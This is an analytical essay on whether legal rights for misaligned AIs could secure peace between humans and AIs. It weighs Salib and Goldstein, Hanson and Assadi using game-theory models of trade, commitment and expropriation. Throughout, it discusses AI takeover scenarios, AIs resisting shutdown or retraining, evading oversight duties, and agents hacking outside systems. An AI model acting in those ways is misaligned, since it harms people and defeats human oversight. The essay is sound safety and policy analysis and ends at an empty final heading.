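In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect that human-level AI systems will be misaligned by default, which would put them in strategic competition with humans. They propose letting such AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that both sides have more to gain from trade than from conflict. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how long AIs would have any use for human work.

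In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan pressed Salib on this. Salib's first example was Alice, a tax lawyer who could do her own taxes in half an hour. She could bill a client $1,000 for that time, so she does better to pay Betty, a slower tax preparer, $300 to do her taxes.

Salib's second example was an AI that values finding prime numbers above everything else and has a limited number of GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. It can use its next GPU to sweep the server racks, or it can hire a human to sweep them and use the GPU to look for primes. The better it gets at finding primes, the more primes it gives up by doing its own sweeping. In that case, Salib said, greater capability would make trade with humans last longer.

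The main objection is that AIs could spend the same resources on more AIs. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal each have a fixed number of workers, and Alice cannot copy herself. If she could produce a second Alice for $100 a day, her half-hour would soon be worth less than $1,000.

Suppose an AI worker uses 5 units of electricity a day and can sweep 100 racks, while a human can sweep 20. If the AIs can always add another worker, and electricity is its only cost, they will pay the human no more than 1 unit a day, because an AI could sweep the same 20 racks with 1 unit. If the human needs the equivalent of 3 units a day for food and shelter, she cannot live on the wage. This is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, since both sides may still gain from trading at some wage below 1, but the gain is too small to keep her alive.

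The human worker is much better off if the AIs cannot get more chips. Suppose each AI worker could otherwise spend the day on research worth 50 units. Sweeping 20 racks takes a fifth of its day, so the AIs would pay the human up to 10 units to do it instead, and she can live on that. Salib's prime-number example is similar because additional GPUs are scarce. But if the AIs can make more chips, the value of an extra AI worker's day should fall towards the cost of providing it, and the most they would pay her falls back towards 1 unit.

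It also matters which resource is scarce. Humans need land and energy to stay alive, but not GPUs. If electricity limits the number of AIs, the 3 units that support the human could run three-fifths of another AI worker, which would sweep 60 racks to her 20. Scarce electricity raises the value of her labour and her upkeep in the same proportion. So the argument holds only if something that AIs want and humans can do without stays scarce. Such a shortage may exist for a while, but I see no general economic reason why it should last.

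Filan raised two difficulties of his own. Wages could fall below what humans need to live on, and explaining a job to a human might take an AI more effort than the job was worth. For example, the racks might be so finely tuned that a sweeper could touch some parts only with one kind of broom and other parts not at all. Salib accepted both points, and agreed that a large oversupply of labour could push wages down to almost nothing. But he argued that nobody can tell from how capable AIs are when trade will end, because that depends on the value of the other things they could be doing. He said his proposal works only if it isn't obvious to either side that trade will end soon. In the meantime, law might help bring about futures in which humans still have something to sell.

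Humans could also lose their property through low wages, without any seizure. A reader of an online post about the article, also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Goldstein replied that a key question is whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. This matters to the sweeper because if she earns 1 unit a day and needs 3, she has to get the other 2 by renting out or selling what she owns. Once she has sold it all, she has only the wage.

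*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic than Salib about how long human work will stay valuable. It describes human comparative advantage as increasingly limited to physical work and work whose results are hard to measure, and both areas as shrinking. Humans keep some value as "verifiers of last resort", because unchecked AI output can create liability. To the extent that this means legal liability, the argument assumes that courts still hold someone responsible for the harm, so it cannot also explain why powerful AIs would keep the courts.

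Humans might lose their land even if AIs wanted to hire them. Salib observed that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without facing a serious military barrier. He thinks it refrains because war is costly and Guatemalans are happy to sell it coffee. But coffee needs growers, so the example is less relevant to a resource that the stronger country could extract without local people's help.

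*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a different kind of leverage for humans. In one of its models, a superintelligence far stronger than humans has a single opportunity to take the zinc they produce. If humans produce for trade, the stock is large and the superintelligence does best by stealing it. If they produce only for their own subsistence, there is so little to steal that it does better to ignore them. Humans move first, so they can hold back future output unless the superintelligence pays them today.

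This works because there is no zinc to take until humans produce it. Humans have no such leverage over a power station that AIs could run or land that AIs could use, because both would be worth just as much to the AIs if every human stopped working.

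## Whether the stronger party can keep a promise to trade

In the zinc example, both sides might have preferred a deal in which humans produced a lot and the superintelligence paid on delivery. But nobody could have forced the superintelligence to pay, so the humans had to ask for payment in advance.

The stronger party faces a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot bind itself to honour it later. Ordinary traders avoid this with contracts that a court will enforce. That is harder when one trader is stronger than everyone else, because a party with the power to enforce a contract can also break it. If a king does not repay a loan, for example, the moneylender has to complain to the king's own judges.

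This hurts the king too, because moneylenders who expect him to default will charge him higher interest or refuse to lend. He may therefore want limits on his own power to default.

### How much future trade a promise needs

Even without a court, the stronger party may keep a promise to trade because it wants future business. Suppose trade earns it 10 a year, while seizing the weaker party's property would earn it 100 once, net of costs, and end trade for good. A patient party will keep trading, because it will make 100 in ten years and can continue to earn after that, while an impatient one will seize the property.

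Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving one unit next year. If trade starts this year and never ends, it is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

This is at least 100 only if δ is at least 0.9. The stronger party is indifferent at exactly 0.9, and at 0.8 all future trade is worth only 50 to it.

The discount factor must also account for the chance that trade will end for some other reason. Suppose the stronger party values next year's income at 95% of this year's and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that trade will stop by then. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so it seizes the property, even though it is fairly patient and trade will probably continue.

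More generally, if trade yields *T* a year and seizure yields *S* once, trade is at least as good when δ ≥ 1 − *T*/*S*.

| Yearly gain from trade | One-time gain from seizure | Lowest δ at which trade is as good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |

Doubling the prize has the same effect as halving what the weaker party contributes, and either can lead the stronger party to break a promise that it may have made sincerely. If δ is 0.92, trade at 10 a year is worth 125, so the stronger party keeps its promise if the prize is 100. If someone then finds gold on the land, as prospectors did in the Black Hills, the prize may rise to 200. Or a new machine may do half of the weaker party's work, so that trade is worth only 62½. In both cases the prize is now worth more to the stronger party than continued trade.

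The calculation assumes that seizure ends trade. If the victims have nowhere else to go, they may have to keep selling to the party that robbed them. If that trade still brings the stronger party 4 a year, it will keep its promise only when δ is at least about 0.94.

The prospect of future trade cannot secure a promise if both sides know when trade will end, however patient they are. In the last year, the stronger party can gain 10 by trading or 100 by seizing the goods, so it will seize them. The weaker party can foresee this and has reason to hide its goods or attack a year earlier. The stronger party then does better to seize before that, and the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier year back to the present.

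### Limits on the ruler

A ruler's promise can also become believable if someone else has the power to stop the ruler from breaking it. The standard historical case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William of Orange and his English allies drove out King James II. The Stuart kings had often quarrelled with Parliament over money and sometimes forced their subjects to lend to them. After the revolution, Parliament gained firmer control over taxes, royal borrowing and the acts of the Crown. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that these institutions let the government commit credibly to upholding property rights.

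Their argument does not depend on a patient king, because a king who wanted to default now needed the consent of people who would lose by it. Lenders could trust the Crown as long as they expected at least one body with a veto to take their side. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarises the underlying point that a rule has very different effects when a sovereign can readily revise it than when he cannot.

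North and Weingast's evidence came largely from public finance, which became much stronger after the Revolution. Critics, whose case Gary Cox sets out in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), say that the most important reforms came gradually, before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. This is a serious objection because lenders who suddenly trusted the government more should have accepted lower rates fairly soon. Cox still thinks the Revolution mattered, but he credits different reforms.

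Whatever the timing, this remedy requires the weaker side to have considerable power. Its members, or people with the same interests, must sit in a body whose consent the ruler needs, and they must have some way to punish a ruler who ignores that body. England's property owners had both, and had just helped to remove a king. North and Weingast explain the new institutions by the winners' desire to protect their own wealth. A veto protects other people's property only to the extent that the veto's holders want to protect it.

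### Traders who leave together

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that guilds gave medieval merchants who traded abroad leverage over foreign rulers, because a guild could organise a boycott.

Suppose 50 merchants visit a port. Each pays the port's ruler 1 a year in tolls and keeps goods there that would be worth 10 to the ruler. If the ruler's discount factor is 0.8, one merchant's future tolls are worth only 5 to him, so he gains by seizing that merchant's goods even if the merchant never returns. But if all 50 leave whenever he robs one of them, he loses tolls worth 250 to gain goods worth 10.

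A boycott is hard to keep up because a ruler who has lost most of his merchants will offer excellent terms to any who break it. The guild therefore has to be able to punish members who do. In 1280 German merchants moved their trade from Bruges to nearby Aardenburg after complaints about their treatment. When the Hanse, the league of German trading towns, declared an embargo against Flanders in 1358, it threatened to permanently expel any town that broke it.

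Joint retaliation works best against a ruler who robs a few merchants at a time. If he can rob all 50 at once, he gains 500 and loses only 250, so the threat to leave together no longer deters him. The threat does deter him if only ten merchants have goods in port at a time, since he can then take at most 100.

So the merchants had to be free to leave, keep most of their wealth out of the ruler's reach, bring trade he could not easily replace, and hold one another to the boycott. They did not need soldiers or votes. Landowners have a harder time meeting these conditions because they cannot move their land.

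### The game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein hope to solve the commitment problem between humans and misaligned AIs with private law. Their model concerns AIs of moderate power, which humans cannot reliably control but which would still run serious risks in a war. Rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

Under current law an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing unwanted goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and courts and police will back the company. An AI that is shut down or retrained can expect to achieve almost none of its goals, so it has reason to resist. Limited resistance would be dangerous for the AI, because humans would respond with greater force. Salib and Goldstein conclude that if either side attacks, it has reason to disable the other permanently.

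The game has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack or ignore the other. Each cell of the table lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring humans. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. The AIs do better to attack either way, and the same is true of humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

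The exact numbers are invented, but their order reflects assumptions about war. A successful attacker gains the resources that the other side would have used. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, and destroys more if both attack. It is better to attack than to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other possible models, including one in which each side would rather leave the other alone as long as the other does the same. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

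Threatening AIs with punishment does not help, since an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Giving AIs only a right not to be shut down might work better. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans would still make the AIs work for them but would treat them less harshly. If the AIs obeyed, they would get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by rebelling. Humans would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AIs.

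That peace is fragile. The AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a successful attack on a passive opponent yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would give up something each time they kept it.

### What contracts add

Ordinary buying and selling can be a prisoner's dilemma too. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if one pays and the other delivers, and 1 each if neither does. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and keeps her money gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller could likewise take her money and keep the goods, so they do not trade. If either can sue, cheating brings only 2, because the court makes the cheat pay and both sides bear some legal costs. Both then do better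 by keeping their side of the deal.

Humans and AIs cannot rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left, or nobody to sue. But they can make small contracts. For example, humans might let an AI use some computers for its own purposes in return for a vaccine. If the humans then withhold the computers, a judge can order them to provide the promised access.

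Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property rights, because otherwise an AI's owner could confiscate whatever it earned. AIs would also need the right to sue people who damage or rob them. If humans were free to destroy an AI that turned down their offer, the offer would be much like a threat.

The two games then combine. In each round, humans and AIs can trade and earn 3 each, or one of them can attack and end the game. One round of trade earns each side far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but 1,667 rounds earn it 5,001. With enough trade ahead, the two sides face the following choice.

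| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still does best by attacking if it expects an attack. Mutual trade and mutual attack are therefore both stable, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

Peace requires less trust when trade is worth more. If trade is worth 5,001, even a 1% chance that the other side will attack makes attacking the better choice. A side that sees a 50% chance of attack will trade only if trade is worth more than 6,000, a total that takes over 2,000 rounds to reach. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be far larger than this, and think legal rights would also help by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

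### What the 1,667 rounds leave out

The count of 1,667 is correct only if a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. According to a note in the article, discounting would generally just mean that more rounds are necessary, but this is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

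The length of a round determines how demanding this is. A discount factor of 0.9994 comes to about 0.80 a year if a round lasts a day, which many people and companies could meet, but hardly anyone could meet it if a round lasts a year. Salib told Filan that real players discount the future and that the model was only meant to build intuition.

Another difficulty with adding up the rounds is that the model fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it had to give back everything it had earned by trading. The article's appendix illustrates this with smaller numbers. A lone attacker gets 10 and each round of trade is worth 4, so three rounds bring in 12, more than the 10 from attacking. But a player that has traded twice already has 8, and if it could keep that and attack in the third round, it would end up with 18.

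Past trade therefore gives neither party a reason to keep its promise. On Salib and Goldstein's numbers, even a very patient party must expect at least 1,667 more rounds each time it decides whether to cooperate, however many it has already played. They do say that their cooperative result requires a game with no fixed last round. It is uncertain, as Salib accepts, whether human labour will stay valuable to AIs for that long.

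There is some evidence that trade makes people less willing to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people studied could expect to go on living beside each other and had no machines to replace their trading partners.

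### When one side is growing stronger

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) examines what happens when the balance of power, fixed in the discussion so far, shifts. A weak side that is growing stronger could avoid war by promising its rival a large enough share of future income, if the rival trusted the promise. But once the weak side has grown stronger, it may want to break the promise, and it will if the shift is large and fast enough. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

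Suppose humans and AIs dispute resources worth 100, of which 10 come from this year and 90 from all later years. Humans have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. So humans can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting now.

If humans wait, they can get at most 10 this year. Next year the AIs will let them have no more than 0.2 × 90 + 10 = 28 of the remaining 90, because the AIs would do better by fighting than by giving up more. Peace is worth at most 38 to humans, so they attack. Both sides would have preferred a split of 65 for humans and 35 for the AIs, since the AIs can expect only 20 from a war this year, but the AIs cannot commit to leaving humans that much later.

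A slower shift would be less dangerous. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 60%, they could get up to 64 of the later income, and peace could be worth 74 to them. The AIs could also prevent the war by handing over something else worth more than 22 today, if they had it. Powell (2004) traces this kind of breakdown to a combination of limited resources, an inability to commit to future transfers, and rapid change.

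A first-strike advantage has much the same effect. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that Powell treats it as a large, sudden shift in power, because a side that holds back lets its opponent gain the advantage. Salib and Goldstein include such an advantage in their model's payoffs, so the humans and AIs in it face this danger even before either side grows stronger.

Filan suggested to Salib that an AI might accept computer chips from a human in return for medical treatment, then use the time before treating her to get better at war. Salib said people should be "medium worried" about this. He accepted that, by backward induction, a war that everyone can foresee would start today, and that a declining power has an especially strong reason to start it.

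The article calls this danger the Thucydides Trap and uses it to argue against relying on a bare right not to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein think contracts escape it because trade creates value instead of just transferring it. This is only partly convincing, because peace also creates value in Powell's account, by avoiding the costs of war, and the sides still fight. In the example above, trade would prevent the war only if humans expected it to bring them more than 22. Once the AIs are stronger, they will have a large say in how much of the gains from trade humans receive.

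Salib and Goldstein also argue that the shift would have to be very large to matter. An AI might still prefer to trade unless it was confident that it could win with few losses and before humans could destroy the resources it wanted. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs will attack as soon as they can win. But humans may not wait until then, because they will be reacting to how much worse their position is getting.

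They propose two ways to keep the balance from shifting too far. The law could grant an AI rights only on condition that it not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It could also require AIs to record how they use their computing power. Salib suggested to Filan that the first human-level AIs might have to accept rules that slowed further AI progress, and that they might agree if they preferred a safer future to a gamble on a better one. These duties address the cause of Powell's problem, but humans have to enforce them throughout. If an AI evades them for long enough to become much stronger, the penalties will no longer deter it.

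The other proposal is to make attacking humans less profitable. Humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would harm AIs much more than it harmed people. If this cut the prize from 5,000 to 1,000, 334 rounds of trade would be enough instead of 1,667. The system would not need a court, but it would work only if the AIs could not disable it first.

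Rights might also make things worse by giving an AI time and money to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model war is almost certain without rights, so the worst that rights can do is delay it and make it more destructive. That reply assumes that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they would leave each other alone even without rights, rights that helped AIs grow stronger could create a new danger.

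Finally, they recommend granting rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for nothing. Because humans would be giving up free labour, this would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate. The AIs have no equally clear way to show what they will do later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Powell's model, and in Fearon's similar one, a rising state never starts a war, because peace lets it keep growing stronger. They doubt that real states always behave this way, and give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as counterexamples. But an AI that does follow this logic will honour its contracts while it is growing stronger, whether or not it intends to honour them afterwards.

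## The argument that AIs would keep property law that protects humans

The prospect of future trade cannot protect people who have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that this limits their proposal. They note that AIs might still buy land or minerals from humans whose work was worthless, because buying would avoid the damage of a war. But the AIs would stop buying once they had what they wanted.

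The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Guive Assadi argue that if AIs own property, they may leave human property alone to keep their own safe. This gives humans a reason for hope even if they are not useful.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson wrote *Prefer Law to Values* in 2009 for the blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what kind of future robots they wanted, and most wanted weak ones with lower status than humans. Experts he met at a workshop were mostly willing to accept powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing something.

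Hanson compared the choice to picking a country to live in. Someone who has to emigrate will want a place where her skills earn a good living, where she can buy what she likes cheaply, and where the law keeps thieves and murderers in check. She is unlikely to choose by reading surveys of the residents' values. If she is retiring, her skills matter less, but she still needs the law. Hanson thought living among robots far more capable than humans would be much like retiring abroad. Humans would have little to offer, but in such a rich world, income from what they owned should buy them a comfortable life if the robots respected their property.

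Hanson added the condition that the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. Suppose a pensioner moves abroad and puts her savings in an ordinary bank. Residents who want their own deposits to be safe will defend the rules that protect hers. If the country has separate banks for foreigners, residents can let those fail without worrying about their own money. The 2009 post gives little reason to expect that robots would share their law with humans, and Hanson was mainly saying what humans should aim for.

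Hanson went further in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future full of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Humans would start out owning everything the em economy grew from, and could live on their investments. People today do not kill retirees and take their savings, he wrote, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems they all rely on, and partly because they have social ties to retirees. Ems might leave humans and their savings alone for the same reasons if they relied on the same systems and kept their ties to humans.

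The comparison between humans and retirees is imperfect because workers today expect to retire, but no em expects to become human. Hanson (2016) responds in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that ems would have retirees of their own. An em's mind, he argues, would become less flexible after a career that felt to it like a century or two, and it could then retire and run at a slower speed. These slow ems would have as much to fear from wars and revolutions as humans would, so they would be humans' allies in keeping the em world stable.

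Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that this is little comfort because ems would experience millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in each human year would be around 40%.

That figure is right if about 100 generations of ems pass in a year, since the chance of surviving them all is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Hanson considers a thousand times human speed typical for ems. At that speed, a year would contain only 40 generations of 25 em years each, and the yearly risk would be 18%. The risk would still reach 40% after two and a half years, which is too high for someone relying on retirement savings.

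Caplan's calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation. If it started at 0.5% and fell by a twentieth each generation, perhaps because institutions that have lasted are likely to keep lasting, the total risk over all generations would stay below 10%. If each generation of ems cared less about humans than the one before, the risk per generation would rise.

In *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could. He had called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become retirees, and he said he knew little about what would happen after the year or two his book covered. Caplan answered on Econlib that he was asking whether his argument was wrong, not for guarantees. The argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out a year into the em era, though Caplan himself did not expect this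 to happen. In a shorter Econlib post (2016), he limited the danger to AIs with human-like minds and thought humans would stay in charge of robot-like ones.

### Assadi's version

Assadi does not rely on affection for retirees. His essay *The case for AI property rights*, which he last edited in January 2026, makes five claims:

1. An economy of many AIs needs secure property.
2. Property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it.
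3. Taking all human property would weaken that expectation.
4. Each AI would then have to worry that it, or others it depends on, could be next.
5. AIs that own property would therefore leave humans theirs, even if humans did no work at all.

Assadi wants the law to let AIs earn wages, refuse tasks, make contracts and own anything a human can own. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview, he told Filan that this would make sense only for AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent from one situation to another, and not for the models of the time. Humans could no longer own AIs, but they could own land, chip makers and other companies. Eventually all humans might be rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than work.

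Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI laboratories simulated tasks that their models learn from by trial and error. Mechanize benefits from further AI development, and his argument makes that development look safer. But AI developers might not welcome a law that let their AIs keep the wages they earn.

### Why AIs would want secure property

In the interview, Assadi gave two reasons why property is useful. It saves people from settling every day who may use what, so a homeowner does not have to go door to door each evening looking for an empty bed. It also rewards effort, since a restaurant owner who expects to lose the restaurant tomorrow may not bother to clean the floors.

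His main evidence is the Bolshevik policy of "war communism" between 1918 and 1921, when the government confiscated most land and factories and took steps towards abolishing money. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the combined population of Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations cannot explain all of these declines. They also hit nearly every owner, which makes them weak evidence about what happens when only one group loses its property.

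This argument doesn't require AIs to have human instincts. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers typically have little property. They expect a good hunter to share his kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder him if he keeps refusing. If humans adopted strong property rights because large economies work badly without them, AIs could adopt them for the same reason. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest, and spend its income on paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but a revolution could fail, so it would have to weigh that risk against a steady supply of paperclips.

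In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to deal with one another and with humans, but also to help make the law. AIs that find property law useful may want to keep it without wanting to keep its protections for humans.

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations, in some cases while developers were testing the agents' hacking skills. This shows that an agent may ignore other people's rights to complete a task. But it is weak evidence against Assadi's argument, because these agents had no wages or savings to lose, and there is no sign that they considered how the break-ins would affect the institutions that protect property.

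### A rule that depends on expectations

Assadi sees the security of property as a focal point, a rule that people follow because each expects the others to follow it. He thinks it can survive without affection, shared values, direct trade or a balance of military power between owners.

Driving on the right is a standard example of such a rule, since a driver who breaks it while everyone else obeys it will probably hurt himself. Property differs in one respect, because a thief gains from stealing while everyone else respects property, unless the others punish him or stop dealing with him. So for the rule to protect humans, enough AIs must treat theft from a human as a threat to themselves and be willing to act on it.

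Filan raised a version of this problem. If each of 200 AIs independently has a 0.5% chance of taking human property, the figure Caplan used for each generation of ems, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Once one has, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police one another because a thief would undermine a system they all used. That could work well against one or a few thieves, but not if the thieves are the AIs that would have to do the policing.

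### The Alaska example

Assadi illustrates why a majority might refrain from robbing a weak minority by asking why the rest of the United States does not expropriate Alaska. He estimates the state's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The law forbids taking it, but the other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and withdraw all rights from Alaskans. They would also easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere and cause an economic catastrophe.

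This is a thought experiment, as Assadi acknowledged to Filan, and it cannot show which of these reasons matters most. The gain is also rather small, since $1 trillion divided among all other Americans is about $3,000 each. Even a modest fear for their own property would be enough to make the seizure not worth it to them.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of when humans would be safe. Suppose humans own a tenth of everything and AIs own the rest. If the AIs take the humans' share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, an AI that had 9 units will have 10. Leaving aside the cost of the seizure and any damage to the economy, that AI is worse off on average if the seizure adds more than a 10% chance that it will later lose everything. The added risk needed to deter the AIs is just over 1% if humans own 1% of everything, and just over 50% if they own half.

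On this calculation, rentiers would therefore be safer once AIs had become much richer than the rentiers. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. The difficult period is earlier, when AIs are strong enough to take human property but humans still own most property.

Filan was not convinced that the Alaskan case was similar enough. The Alaskans would put up some fight, and he saw a symmetry between an Alaskan and himself, whereas humans who produced nothing would be in a different position from AIs that did all the work. Assadi replied that weak groups such as insurgents often inflict a lot of damage even when they lose, so humans might be able to blow up some things that AIs wanted. Filan added that humans would have more to destroy if AIs owned very valuable things, though the AIs might also be much better at protecting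 them. Assadi later said, however, that he would not be at all optimistic about humans who were carrying out a lot of terrorism against AIs.

### Telling useful owners from useless ones

Filan's main objection was that AIs could take humans' property without making other owners feel unsafe. Property rights are useful because people who do useful work need them. If humans no longer did such work, AIs could take the property of everyone who didn't contribute and still protect everyone else's, so working AIs would have no reason to fear losing their own.

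Assadi answered by imagining three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in increasing order of capability. A may be useful today, but better AIs will one day make it obsolete, and it will then be living on its savings, as humans are. So A, like anyone who plans to retire, should not want a rule that lets the others liquidate the useless.

This is a good answer if AIs expect to become obsolete fairly soon. Suppose an AI could increase its property from 9 to 10 by joining in a seizure, but would then face a 50% chance of losing everything when it became obsolete. If its annual discount factor is 0.9 and its property does not grow, a loss in ten years counts for about a third as much as a loss today. The expected loss is then 1.7, more than the 1 it would gain, so it leaves humans alone. If obsolescence is 20 years away, the expected loss is only 0.6 and it joins the seizure.

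Assadi's argument thus needs progress to be fast enough that AIs worry about their successors, but slow enough that no AI can get far ahead of all the others, because an AI that depends on nobody has no use for a shared rule. Both conditions could hold, but faster progress makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

Filan also asked what would happen if AI progress stopped and the best AIs had no better successors to fear. Assadi thought that this was far off. He suggested that even then, the economy might keep changing as fashions and ways of running companies changed, so the AI that was best at making one year's popular toy might not be best at making the next year's. He also suggested that AIs might want to retire. He called these ideas speculative and did not want to rest his argument on them.

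AIs might also avoid obsolescence through regular upgrades. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought upgrading AIs would be much easier, because engineers could design them for it, whereas brains did not evolve to be easy to modify. Assadi replied that an emulated human brain would share some of an AI's advantages. But the objection holds even if humans can keep up, because an AI that expects an upgrade before it becomes obsolete has less reason to care how the other AIs treat anyone obsolete.

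### Strikes and seized hardware

The strongest AIs may know that nobody will ever expropriate them. Assadi thinks they could still have a reason not to expropriate humans, because they employ or trade with weaker AIs. If the weaker AIs see humans lose everything, they may fear that they are next and go on strike, or refuse to work for the same wages.

In Filan's example, the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Suppose the best AIs pay the weaker ones 40 a year, and that if the best AIs seize human property, the weaker ones will demand 5% more to make up for the new risk. Paying that extra 2 a year for ever is equivalent to losing 20 today at a discount factor of 0.9. The best AIs would therefore gain by seizing human property worth 30 but not property worth 10.

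The weaker AIs would more plausibly ask for higher pay than strike. Each could ask on its own, whereas they would have to enforce a strike on one another, much as medieval guilds had to enforce boycotts on merchants. But they can get higher pay only if they have another employer or can afford to stop working. If the best AIs can force them to work or replace them cheaply, the weaker AIs' fear costs the best AIs very little.

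Filan suggested that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and replace them with more copies of themselves, run on the same computers. The two agreed that human conquerors cannot do this, since invading Alaska, for example, would not create copies of the invaders there. Seizure might therefore be more tempting for AIs than it has been for people.

Assadi replied that computers are much easier to break than land. If the weaker AIs in a data centre knew that an attack was coming, they could blow themselves up and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought that owners would make valuable computers harder to break. Assadi observed that people have taken less care of the average computer as computers have become cheaper. This is better evidence about laptops than about a data centre worth fighting over, and Assadi accepted that the question was open.

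His better reply was that small models may remain the best choice for simple, repetitive tasks, because nobody wants to build a gigantic brain to do them. If so, AIs that destroyed the current small models would soon have to build more.

Each of these answers protects the weaker AIs directly but humans only indirectly. A weaker AI that can threaten to wreck its own computers has a defence that does not depend on human property rights. It will use that threat on behalf of humans only if it believes it would also be in danger if they lost their property.

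### What humans would keep

Even if the argument works, humans could still lose some of their property. Filan asked whether Assadi expected a war in which humans lost, say, 10% of their property. Assadi thought this much less likely if AIs had rights. But he expected future states with different mixtures of humans and AIs to keep having wars and revolutions, in which some owners would lose their property. He claimed only that this is very different from all humans losing everything.

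Taxes could also take a great deal from humans without breaking any rule that AIs rely on. Suppose humans live entirely on rents, while a typical AI gets 90% of its income from wages and 10% from rents. A 50% tax on rents takes half of the humans' income but only 5% of the AI's. Everyone pays the same rate, and every deed is still valid. Humans might call this partial expropriation, but an AI would have little reason to see it as the first step towards losing its own property.

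*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people hold property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could give them more legitimate power and so make a gradual or sudden takeover easier. Assadi's argument applies only to AIs that own enough to fear losing it, and that same wealth could help them seize the rest.

Another question is why a company would spend a fortune building an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi says the company would have to train the AI to want to repay the cost, which would give the company a commercial reason to work on alignment. In the interview, he recalled Filan asking Salib whether Salib's proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development, and he took the question to apply to his own proposal too. Filan pointed out that a company that could make its AI hand over its wages could probably make it do anything else,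 in which case humans would hardly need property rights to protect them.

Assadi accepted that his proposal would discourage companies from building AIs if alignment turned out to be hard, and he counted that in its favour. But he expects the first AIs to be easy to align and thinks later ones may drift from their makers' goals. Humans would then need a legal system that still protected them. As a compromise, the law could give the developer a share of the AI's earnings.

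### Arrangements that would leave humans out

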